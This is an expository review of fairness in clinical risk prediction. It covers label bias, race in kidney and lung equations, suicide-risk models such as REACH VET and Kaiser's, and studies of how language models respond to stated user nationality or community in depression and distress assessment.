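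Adding race to a model of depression risk made almost no difference in *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* (de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used the health records of 16,159 patients to predict who would be diagnosed with depression within a month of starting cancer treatment. The AUC was 0.74 with or without race. The model underestimated risk for women and Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients, and adding race didn't improve its calibration. Fewer than 20 of the Black patients had a diagnosis of depression, so the model had very little data on what predicts depression in that group.

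### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The model's estimates for Asian patients were higher than their rate of diagnosis, but they may have been closer to the truth. In de Hond and colleagues' data, 3.2% of White patients but only 1.6% of Asian patients were diagnosed with depression. Asian patients may really have been depressed half as often, or their cancer doctors may have overlooked depression more often. The researchers acknowledge that their outcome depends on the care team recognizing depression. If the doctors did overlook many Asian patients, a model given race can learn the lower rate of diagnosis and underestimate these patients' risk.

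This is label bias, and it limits Manski's argument because an attribute may relate differently to the recorded outcome than to the true one. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, illustrate this with crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crime.

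They also prove when it is better to leave a feature out. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded outcome on which the model trains, Z the feature in question and X all the other features. For a model in which the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out predicts the true outcome at least as well if

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

Among people with the same other features, Z is associated with higher true risk but lower recorded risk, or the reverse.

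An invented example shows how this could happen with depression. Suppose equal numbers of people from groups A and B complain of insomnia, and 8% of those in group A and 10% of those in group B are depressed, but doctors diagnose 60% of the depressed people in group A and only 30% in group B. The recorded rates are then 4.8% and 3.0%. A model with the group attribute gives group B the lower score, although its members are at higher risk. A model without it gives everyone 3.9%, which is too low for both groups but doesn't rank group B below group A. The model with the attribute would still score better in an audit that treated the diagnoses as the truth.

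If the recorded outcomes contain only random errors, unrelated to the group or the other features, extra information will generally improve the prediction. Designers often can't tell whether the errors are random, because that requires knowing the true outcomes. Leaving out the group attribute doesn't correct bad labels. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, describe a health algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of how ill they were. A 2019 study found that the algorithm underestimated illness in Black patients and cut their access to extra care by more than half.

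Better labels address the cause of the bias. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) trained models of postpartum depression on the screening scores of 19,430 patients instead of on diagnoses. The models were not very accurate, with average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64, but they missed fewer cases among racial and ethnic minorities, the opposite of the usual bias. Screening scores can be biased too, but researchers can compare them with doctors' judgments. *Prenatal Depression and Symptom Severity by Maternal Race and Ethnicity* makes this comparison for 20 groups of pregnant women in California, counting a woman as undiagnosed if she scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 but had no diagnosis of depression.

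### Too few people to tell

Even with perfect labels, a designer may have too little data to find out whether an attribute helps. Cornelis and colleagues trained a model to predict whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, then added age and race. Accuracy rose by 0.26 percentage points overall. It rose for White patients of all ages but fell by 0.26 points for non-White patients over 45 and by 2.16 points for younger non-White patients. White patients made up 72% of the test set, so their small gains outweighed the losses.

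Those losses could themselves be due to chance. Cornelis and colleagues calculated the minimum size m that each group must have before any statistical test can reliably show that an attribute helps every group. For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size,

m ≥ ln(1 + 4 · 2^k · (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

Here k is the number of yes-or-no attributes, which divide people into 2^k groups, ε is the smallest improvement worth detecting, and v is the acceptable chance that the test gives the wrong answer in the hardest cases. With one attribute and a 25% chance of error, detecting a five-point improvement takes at least 440 people per group, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 11,000. When testing whether the attribute improves sensitivity, only people truly at risk count toward these totals. If 5% of each group is at risk, finding 440 of them means testing 8,800 members of each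 group. By comparison, the audit of Twitter users in seven countries included 15 depressed Nigerians.

### Differences within a group

A group attribute can also do harm by averaging over people who differ. Suppose that group A in the earlier example consists of two communities of 5,000 people, both with 5% at risk. In one, 80% of those at risk and 40% of the rest mention pain or exhaustion. In the other, the figures are 40% and 50%. The averages are 60% and 45%, the same as the figures for group A as a whole.

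The positive predictive value of a mention is 9.5% in one community and 4.0% in the other. In the first, a mention is stronger evidence than it is in group B. In the second, it indicates slightly lower risk than the community's overall rate of 5%. The monitor assigns a mention the same value, 6.6%, in both communities. With a threshold of 7%, it would ignore mentions from people in the first community, for whom the generalization works best.

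The race-adjusted model of Zink and colleagues has the same weakness. It nearly disregards family history for all Black participants because their records are unreliable on average. If a Black participant knows for certain that her mother had colorectal cancer, the model still gives that almost no weight. Using a measure of how reliable each person's answer is would serve her better than using her race. But when Zink and colleagues treated "don't know" as a separate answer, family history still predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants, so a simple fix like this may not be enough.

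Some people don't fit the available categories. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the algorithm, did not see themselves in its racial categories. Most respondents were still comfortable with medical calculators using race. They were less comfortable with postal codes, which designers sometimes use instead. Whether it is fair to judge a person by a group average, even an accurate one, is a separate moral question.

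### Race correction in medicine

Doctors have already argued over whether to use group attributes in much simpler formulas. To estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, laboratories long used an equation that raised the result for Black patients by about 16%. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the justification was a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to about 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment got 20.9 and could not yet start building up that time.

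*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that in June 2022, after a task force recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that omits race, the US transplant network made that equation compulsory for new registrations. Transplant centers also had to restore lost waiting time to Black candidates. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of the 274 eligible patients at one center regained time, 2.7 years on average. Another 104 regained none because the center didn't have the laboratory records needed to show they qualified.

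Lung tests compare a patient's breathing with what is normal for someone of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 equations also set a lower normal value for Black people, so a Black patient with damaged lungs could look healthy. In 2022 researchers replaced them with a single equation that averages over four racial groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that using this equation still amounts to assuming that 62% of the difference in lung function between Black and White Americans came from harmful conditions such as pollution and dangerous work. They had earlier estimated the true share at about 26%.

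Removing race from the lung equations makes Black patients more likely to get a diagnosis and treatment, but it also makes Black applicants to fire departments more likely to fail the breathing test. In 1978, American regulators required a racial adjustment for cotton workers to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants.

Medical societies had removed race from kidney, lung, heart and childbirth calculators by May 2026. Two other societies kept it in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures, arguing that removing it would reduce accuracy too much for underserved patients.

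## Suicide-risk models in health records

Like the developers of those calculators, hospitals that predict suicide from health records must decide whether to use race. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's model has calculated scores in the background of routine visits since 2019. It uses race as an input, according to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk*. The VA's REACH VET also used race until 2025. The largest test of how such models perform across racial groups examined neither of them.

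### Fourteen million visits

In 2021 Yates Coley and colleagues at the health insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente built two models that predict whether a patient will die by suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. Their data covered nearly 14 million visits to seven American health systems between 2009 and 2017. The predictors included race and ethnicity, diagnoses, prescriptions, past suicide attempts and answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021). One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each predictor, and the other was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The team trained both models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half.

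| Patients' recorded race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 |

The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.828 for White patients (95% confidence interval 0.815 to 0.840) but only 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (0.513 to 0.686), which is not much better than guessing. Flagging the 10% of visits with the highest scores identified 62.2% of White patients' visits that preceded a suicide, but only 27.5% of such visits by patients with no recorded race and 10.0% of such visits by Black patients. Both models worked well for Hispanic and Asian patients, so being in a minority did not by itself make someone's risk hard to predict.

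The figures for the two smallest groups are imprecise. The test half probably contained only about ten visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients that preceded a suicide, and one person could have made several of them. For Black patients, the two models' sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7% correspond to flagging three and two visits out of 30. But the upper end of the confidence interval for the 10.0% is only 23%, far below the figure for White patients, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

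### Why including race did not close the gap

In a logistic regression, race on its own adds the same amount to the score of everyone in a group:

score = (weights × other predictors) + β for the person's group

Adding β doesn't change the order of the group's members. The AUC within a group depends only on that order, so no value of β could have raised the 0.599. Raising it would require better predictors or weights that differ between groups.

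β does affect who passes a threshold that all groups share. The recorded suicide rate after Black patients' visits was about a fifth of the rate after White patients' visits, so a β that fits the data would lower Black patients' scores and keep more of them out of the top 10%. Including race may therefore have made the sensitivity for Black patients worse, although the team would have to run the model without race to find out.

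A random forest can do more with race, because it can split patients by race and then apply different rules to each branch. It still did no better for Black patients, probably because it had so few cases to learn from. Of roughly 1,570 visits in the training half that preceded a suicide, only about 30 were by Black patients and ten by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The logistic regression had a further obstacle. The team fitted it with a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimize

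prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all weights)

where λ sets the penalty for using more or larger weights. An extra weight for one group survives only if it reduces the total error by more than it adds to the penalty. A weight that helps with ten cases in 1,570 will rarely do that.

The records may also have been less informative for some groups. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) points out that Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have less access to mental health care and are less likely to receive a diagnosis when they do get care. In the records, a seriously depressed patient with no diagnosis looks much like a healthy one. A model that includes race can treat a blank record as less reassuring in some groups, but it still can't identify which patients with blank records are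 in danger.

A lower threshold for Black patients would flag more of them, but NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, summarizing the study, warns that separate thresholds could expose people at low risk to unnecessary and intrusive interventions. If a lower threshold flagged visits by Black patients with three times their group's average recorded risk, only about one flagged visit in 6,000 would precede a suicide.

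Neither of Coley's models was in clinical use. Kaiser Permanente's clinics used models that predict suicide attempts, and the institute says that an audit of the one in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparities. The institute gives no figures, and Kaiser was checking its own model, but the result is plausible because attempts are much more common than deaths and so provide more cases to learn from. Even studies of attempts can have too few cases. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* found that some models detected none of the Black patients who attempted suicide, but one test group included only one such patient and another included twelve.

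### REACH VET from 2017 to 2025

VA researchers published a trial version of their model in 2015 with 381 variables. Ronald Kessler of Harvard then used LASSO to reduce these to 61, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*. The VA launched the program in April 2017, and staff contact the 0.1% of patients it flags each month.

Being a White man raised a patient's score in the V.A.'s suicide-risk model. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, investigated the model in 2024. Its article in The Markup, *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, found that the model also gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women. The model left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among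 women veterans.

Matthew Miller, who directed suicide prevention at the VA, replied that the agency had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but that it was not among the most powerful predictors. He said that divorce and widowhood predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA official told GovExec that the model prioritized people at the highest risk, not men, but acknowledged that being male "does have a positive value".

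The VA could be right about these averages and still miss the patients at greatest risk. Suppose men's yearly suicide risk is 20 per 100,000. Among women, the risk is 30 for the third who have experienced sexual trauma and 6 for the rest, an average of 14. A model based only on patients' sex would assign 20 to every man and 14 to every woman. Both figures are perfectly calibrated, but the model ranks every man above the women at greatest risk. Because the list has a fixed length, those women lose their places to men at lower risk.

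Choosing variables by their overall predictive power makes this kind of mistake more likely. Women are roughly a tenth of VA patients, so a variable that matters mainly for them adds little to accuracy across the whole population. Underreporting weakens it further. About one in three women tell the VA that they experienced military sexual trauma, but the Military.com article *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* says that anonymous surveys put the true share at possibly more than two in three. If it is exactly two in three, then half of the women whose records say "no" have experienced it too. Let r₁ be the suicide risk of women with this history and r₀ the risk of women without it. If women who report the trauma have the same risk as those who don't, the difference that appears in the records is

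r₁ − (r₁ + r₀)/2 = (r₁ − r₀)/2

or half the real difference. Naomi Mathis of the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans made the same objection to GovExec without the algebra. She said the VA was calling the trauma statistically insignificant while many cases went unreported.

In 2025 the VA launched REACH VET 2.0, which dropped race and ethnicity as predictors and added military sexual trauma and partner violence. The sexual trauma variable will probably help many men. One in 50 men report such trauma, and if the reporting rates hold for all of the VA's 9 million patients, about 160,000 men and 270,000 women would report it.

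It is much harder to say whether the new version finds more of the people at risk. In 2024 the VA told GovExec that it had tested the old model for fairness across demographic groups and was doing the same for the candidates to replace it. It doesn't seem to have published results by race or sex for either version. At the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' September 2025 hearing, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's chief AI officer said that the program had identified over 130,000 veterans since 2017 and reduced suicide attempts. The old version must have identified most of those veterans. The VA also changed many variables at once, so even a clear improvement wouldn't show the effect of dropping race. To measure that, the VA would have to run the new model with and without race on the same patients.

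### How many suicides the old model caught

The argument over race and sex was about a list that included very few of the veterans who later died by suicide. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the 61-variable model to patient records from five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.3 million patients died by suicide. The model flagged 6,276 patients, 3.4 of whom died by suicide, so it missed 98.1% of the suicides. Only about one flagged patient in 1,850 died by suicide that month.

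Even a list of 6,276 people that included every suicide would have a positive predictive value of less than 3%. Flagged patients were 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the others. The model did better on attempts and deaths combined, identifying 325 of 2,236 a month. Outreach to flagged patients may have prevented some deaths and made the model look worse than it was, but Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal. An earlier evaluation linked the program to a 5% reduction in the probability of a recorded suicide attempt, but not to a reduction in deaths.

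Flagged patients account for about 40 deaths a year, so an audit comparing deaths by race and sex would take many years to produce a clear answer. An audit of attempts would have nearly a hundred times as many cases.

The same researchers also tested the effect of giving a model like REACH VET information about a group. They studied veterans who had recently been in jail, in court or in trouble with the police, a group with one of the highest suicide rates in VA care. These veterans made up 0.8% of patients in 2018 but 11.8% of those flagged, although the model had no variable for legal trouble. Its other variables, such as diagnoses and earlier suicide attempts, apparently accounted for much of their extra risk.

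Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, used data from 2021 to predict suicide attempts and deaths together. Adding a label for legal involvement changed nothing. Training a separate model on veterans with legal involvement reduced the share of cases missed from 55.1% to 52.7%, or about four more people found each month, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers added four signs that VA clinicians associated with this group (family conflict, severe pain, a positive suicide screen, and an earlier attempt that caused injury), the share missed rose slightly to 53.6%.

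The four signs are comparable to a cultural generalization because experienced clinicians believed they mattered especially in one group, even though legal trouble is not a culture. The existing variables may already have covered most of what the clinicians had noticed. Meerwijk and colleagues suggest that measuring the signs differently might work better.

Changing the outcome the models were trained to predict seems to have mattered more than any of the group information. The VA's 2018 model, trained only on deaths, missed 71.9% of attempts and deaths among veterans with legal trouble. The 2021 model, trained on both, missed 55.1%. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the researchers tested the 2021 model on its own training data and defined the group a little differently.

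### Borrowed models in an American Indian population

Coley's results suggest that a hospital serving American Indian patients should not rely on a model built elsewhere. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues expected the same in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024). With the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe, they tested Vanderbilt's model and one from the Mental Health Research Network, which had also supported Coley's study. The test covered 331,588 visits to an Indian Health Service unit in the southwestern United States, where 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. They compared both models with the unit's existing practice of using questionnaires and recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts.

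| | Network model | Vanderbilt model | Existing screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for attempts within 90 days | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| AUC for deaths within 90 days | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Visits flagged per visit followed by an attempt, at about 35% sensitivity | 50 | 172 | 39 |
| The same, at 70% sensitivity | 123 | 216 | not possible |

The network model ranked these patients nearly as well as Coley's model had ranked White patients, but its advantage over screening is smaller than the AUCs suggest. When both found about a third of the visits that preceded an attempt, screening needed slightly fewer alerts for each such visit, though the difference could be chance. Screening did, however, miss every suicide death. The model's main advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to find more people, which they can't do with a yes-or-no questionnaire.

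Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Coley's 0.599 and the 0.86 here, even though both figures rest on few deaths. Part of the gap may come from differences between the patients. A depression diagnosis was the network model's most useful predictor in the Apache sample, but it is less useful in a mental health clinic, where many patients have that diagnosis. The Apache records were probably better too. Most of these patients got their care from a single health system, and the data on deaths came from the tribe's own suicide surveillance program, which may catch cases that other records miss. If so, the low figure in Coley's study came from what the health systems had recorded about American Indian patients rather than from anything unusual in how those patients become suicidal.

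Both models' risk estimates were inaccurate at first. Haroz and colleagues recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with locally observed rates. This corrected the estimates, but it couldn't improve the Vanderbilt model's poor ranking of patients because it keeps them in the same order. Body mass index was the third most important predictor when Vanderbilt built the model but the 810th in the Apache sample. Haroz and colleagues suspect that the model relied too much on counts of billing and administrative codes, which depend on how each hospital keeps its records. The network's developers had chosen fewer predictors, based on known risk factors. Vanderbilt's use of race is unlikely to have helped, because its validation data had no separate category for American Indian patients and only 2.7% of the patients were of "other" race.

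The results come from adults in one tribal community, but they have some support from elsewhere. In *Validating a predictive algorithm for suicide risk with Alaska Native populations*, Shaw, Beans and colleagues applied the network's predictors and weights to Alaska Native and American Indian patients in Alaska, and Haroz and colleagues describe the models as highly accurate there. Researchers have also built new models from Indian Health Service records. The news item *predictive models show promise in preventing suicide* (2025) reports that these were right 82% of the time, compared with 64% for current screening. Those percentages are probably AUCs of 0.82 and 0.64. If so, a model made for this population ranks patients about as well as the network's model.

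### Death records and race-specific models

Separate models by race have produced a more promising result in a related task, deciding whether a death was a suicide. Medical examiners and coroners record a death as "undetermined" when they can't tell. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* counted 80,235 suicides and 10,962 undetermined deaths among White Americans from 2003 to 2005, and 5,707 and 1,856 among Black Americans. That is 14 undetermined deaths per 100 suicides for White people and 33 for Black people, which suggests that medical examiners and coroners overlook a larger share of Black suicides.

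*Using Natural Language Processing to Improve Suicide Classification Requires Consideration of Race* (2022) used the short accounts that investigators in 37 states wrote about violent deaths in 2017. The researchers trained classifiers to tell known suicides from homicides, then applied them to the undetermined deaths. A classifier trained on all races labelled fewer than half of these as suicides. With a separate classifier for each race, the estimated share of suicides among Black people's undetermined deaths rose to about the usual level for White people. The phrases that best predicted suicide also differed by race.

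Nusrat Rahman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Suicides among Black People May Be Vastly Undercounted* that examiners consistently record less about Black people's deaths. Accounts of White suicides more often mention depression, anxiety or medication, while those of Black people's deaths are shorter and often contain phrases such as "no further details". A classifier trained mostly on White cases relies on psychiatric history that examiners record less often for Black people. A separate classifier for Black people can give more weight to what the shorter accounts contain, but it then learns how officials write about Black people, which may have little to do with how Black people express distress.

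This is good evidence that the usual signs of suicide in these records depend on race, but weaker evidence that the separate classifiers label individual deaths correctly. Nobody knows the true cause of the undetermined deaths, so the researchers could not count the classifiers' errors. Using homicides for comparison is also a problem, because many of the doubtful cases are drug overdoses that were either suicides or accidents. An accidental overdose at home may resemble a suicide much more than it resembles a shooting, so the classifier could label it a suicide.

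If the undercount is real, it creates label bias in models such as Coley's, because a model trained on death records will underestimate Black patients' risk. Clinicians can make the same mistake. The psychiatrist Paul Nestadt told Scientific American that they learn from official statistics to look for suicide risk in White men, so they might miss it in a Black man. Nora Volkow, director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, estimated that about 15% of undetermined overdose deaths are suicides. Counting these deaths as suicides would raise the suicide rate for Black Americans by 67%, according to the magazine. The same increase in Coley's data would raise the rate after Black patients' visits from 0.56 to about 0.94 per 10,000. That is still little more than a third of the rate for White patients, so an undercount of this size would explain only part of the difference.

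## Telling a language model who the user is

The suicide-risk models in health records took race from a database field, but a language model can take it from a sentence. A developer may write in the prompt that the user is Japanese or a veteran, or the user may mention it, and nobody decides how much weight the fact should carry in either case. An auditor can read the weight for race directly from a logistic regression. The practical way to learn the effect in a language model is to run the same material with and without the identity and compare the outputs.

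### Playing a patient from another country

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, asked whether language models reproduce the familiar claim that Eastern patients express depression through the body and Western patients through moods. Clinical studies support only a much weaker version of that claim. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that it was, for example, a Japanese person with depression, and asked it to pick the symptoms it was experiencing from a list of 14. The Western personas were American, Canadian and Australian, and the Eastern personas were Japanese, Chinese and Indian. In half of the prompts, the researchers also told the model to pay close attention to its cultural background.

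The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o. They also tried MentaLLaMA, a model that its developers had trained on mental health data, but it wouldn't give usable answers. Each model chose one, three or five symptoms, 100 times in every setting. Five of the 14 symptoms were bodily, and the score was

alignment = P(bodily symptom | Eastern persona) − P(bodily symptom | Western persona)

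A positive score means that the model followed the expected pattern. With English prompts, this happened in only 3 of 30 settings, and in all three the model could pick just one symptom. In the clearest case, GPT-4o with the instruction about culture chose a bodily symptom 73% of the time for Eastern personas and 38% for Western ones. In most other settings, nationality hardly mattered. The models chose fatigue and low mood far more often than most other symptoms whichever country they were given, and they chose much the same symptoms when the prompt named no country.

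Sakai and colleagues then wrote the Eastern prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Alignment rose in 15 of the 30 settings, including all six for DeepSeek, the only model whose gain was statistically significant. It fell in all six for GPT-4o. The gains are hard to interpret because the team compared Eastern personas in their own languages with Western personas in English. DeepSeek may select more bodily symptoms whenever it is prompted in Chinese or Hindi, even for an American persona. The team did not check this by testing an American persona in Chinese.

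The models showed even less sign of stable cultural knowledge in a reverse test, where they were given one symptom and had to choose which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. Only 4 of 40 settings matched the expected pattern, and in 31 the models favoured the same nationality for both bodily and psychological symptoms. Qwen assigned nearly every symptom to Canadians rather than Chinese people, but assigned every symptom to Chinese people when prompted to consider cultural nuances.

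### Whether a model should match the pattern

Sakai and colleagues treat the mismatch as a failing. They suggest chatbots could be made to emphasize bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries and psychological ones for users from Western countries. But they concede the East–West difference may depend on the situation, since it changes between interviews and questionnaires. If it does depend on the situation, the benchmark rewards models for applying the difference where it may not hold.

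The patients in Hunan and Toronto did not differ significantly in how often they volunteered low mood or fatigue, so a model that ranks both symptoms near the top for everyone is closer to those patients than one that passes the test. GPT-4o passed in one setting partly by choosing fatigue for Eastern personas and loss of interest for Western ones, a contrast the Hunan data don't support.

The symptom list also leaves out pain. Its five bodily items are fatigue, disturbed sleep, changes in weight or appetite, agitation, and genitourinary symptoms. No model could therefore have selected headaches or chest pain, the complaints for which the generalization is best known.

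Two of the results are worrying even if the benchmark is flawed. With English prompts, the models almost never chose suicidal thoughts for any persona, although 84% of the depressed Chinese patients in Parker's Malaysian sample reported them. Sakai and colleagues suspect that safety training suppresses the topic. Llama also chose worthlessness and guilt more often for Eastern personas in every English setting, whereas the clinical studies find self-criticism more typical of Western patients. A developer who adds "consider the user's culture" to a prompt may therefore get an association that clinical research doesn't support.

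### Invented patients in four languages

Developers also use persona-based data generation, in which a language model plays a series of fictional people and the developer saves the conversations to train or test other systems. The method is attractive in mental health because real clinical conversations are private and, outside English, scarce. Most personas that clinicians have checked are in English, so an obvious shortcut is to keep the persona and change its nationality and language.

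Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, tested that shortcut. They took 12 validated personas, each with a score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, and made Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions that spoke Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi. The rest of each persona stayed the same, in English. GPT-4o-mini played a therapist and interviewed each persona five times, which gave 60 dialogues per language. Five models then compared all 66 pairs of personas in each language and judged which persona was more depressed, without seeing the scores. The table shows how often each judge was right, excluding pairs it called a tie.

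| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Llama did no better in Bengali than guessing, which would give 50%. Its mistakes there were mostly large, since about three quarters of them involved two personas from different severity categories rather than the same one. DeepSeek-R1-8B's 98% in English slightly overstates its performance, because the reported rates imply that it called ten of the 66 English pairs a tie.

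Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language weakens the clinical signs in the dialogues. They acknowledge that the judges may be at fault instead, and the Bengali results in the table suggest this. Two larger models ranked over 90% of the pairs correctly on the same Bengali dialogues, so most of the signs must have been there. The larger models' accuracy fell more in Hindi and Mandarin, where the dialogues may be less clear. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the therapist's half of each dialogue, which may have made the dialogues easier for it to judge.

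No clinician or native speaker read the dialogues, which matters more than the accuracy figures. A persona could keep its place in the ranking and still sound like a translated American or a stereotype of a Bangladeshi. A risk monitor trained on such dialogues would learn a language model's portrayal of depressed people in Dhaka. Despite its small numbers, the Nigerian Pidgin screener at least started from recordings of Nigerians.

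### Naming the writer's community

A prompt can instead name the community that a real message comes from. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums used by men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. None of the forums is mainly about mental health. The team paid 321 people in the United States to rate the posts as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress. At least four members of the relevant group rated each post knowing which forum it came from, and at least four non-members rated it from the text alone. The team then judged the models against the group members' combined rating.

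Insiders and outsiders rated the posts similarly. Both groups saw some distress in 77% of them, and individual insiders agreed with the standard 82.3% of the time, compared with 80.5% for outsiders. But the team had deliberately chosen many posts with obvious distress, which anyone can recognize. Among 240 posts picked without that filter, fathers' odds of seeing distress in other fathers' posts were about seven times those of outsiders (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 22).

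Insiders noticed things in individual posts that outsiders missed. A pregnant woman joked that the baby would burst out of her as in the film *Alien*. Mothers rated the post moderate or worse, but outsiders saw no distress in it. A veteran wrote that sudden fireworks brought on a feeling of losing touch with reality. Outsiders rated this moderate or worse, but veterans, who knew how common the reaction is, rated it mild.

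Aquilina and colleagues tested three open-weight families (Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ministral-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B), each in three versions from different stages of training. They also tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The table shows how often some of these models' ratings differed from the insiders' rating when the prompt didn't mention the community.

| Rater | Too high | Too low |
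|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3-7B (reasoning version) | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B (reasoning version) | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (reasoning version) | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% |

The open-weight models overestimated distress. The human outsiders also lacked inside knowledge but erred about equally in both directions, so that lack doesn't explain the models' overestimates. The explanations two of the models gave for their ratings suggest a cause, although they may not reflect how the models reached those ratings. In one post, a man with a high income and no family wrote that he had lost all hope and asked how others in his position felt. Qwen3 matched "lost all hope" to the word "hopelessness" in its instructions and rated the post in the top category, although it described no effect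 on his daily life.

GPT-5's errors would matter in a monitor, even though it looks balanced in the table. It rated about half of the posts without distress too high. It also rated 39% of the posts with moderate or worse distress too low at minimal reasoning effort, and 47% with more effort. In effect, it pushed ratings towards the middle. Claude Opus 4 was less inclined to identify distress, so it missed more of it.

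The humans and models received the same instructions, which define the lowest category as a post with no first-person statement of a negative state such as anxiety or sadness. Like the prompt in *Lost in Delusion*, this wording overlooks distress that people express through the body, and the models dismissed physical symptoms for this reason in some of their explanations.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed cases

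The team next told the open-weight models that they were members of the forum and should judge as its members would. In another version, the team also showed the models example posts with the community's ratings. The figures for single forums come from that version, so they reflect the label and the examples together.

Overestimation fell for all six forums, and underestimation rose. On the women's forum, the share of posts the models rated too low rose from 8% to 17%. Total error there still fell slightly, so overestimates must have fallen by roughly ten points. On the men's forum, overestimates fell from 27% to 24% but underestimates rose from 12% to 18%, so total error rose. For the other five forums, total error fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

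A designer could get much of this by raising the threshold for an alert, without mentioning the community. The smaller models gained more than a higher threshold would give them. Ministral's score on a measure that weights the three categories equally rose from 0.52 to 0.59, which suggests that it sorted the posts better and didn't just lower its ratings. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the open-weight models, gained almost nothing. Aquilina and colleagues didn't give the community to GPT-5, Gemini or Claude, so nobody knows how this would affect Claude Opus 4, which already underestimated the risk a third of the time.

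One case shows how the added context can go wrong. A veteran with a pending disability rating wrote about feeling like a fraud for never having seen combat, and mentioned "icky thoughts" about self-harm. Veterans rated the distress as mild. When Qwen3 was not told the community, it treated the phrase as a sign of suicidal thinking and chose the top category. When it was given the community and the examples, it matched the post to others about benefits that had been rated as showing no distress, and gave it the same rating. Both ratings differed from the veterans' rating, but only the second would have kept a possible mention of suicide from reaching a human reviewer.

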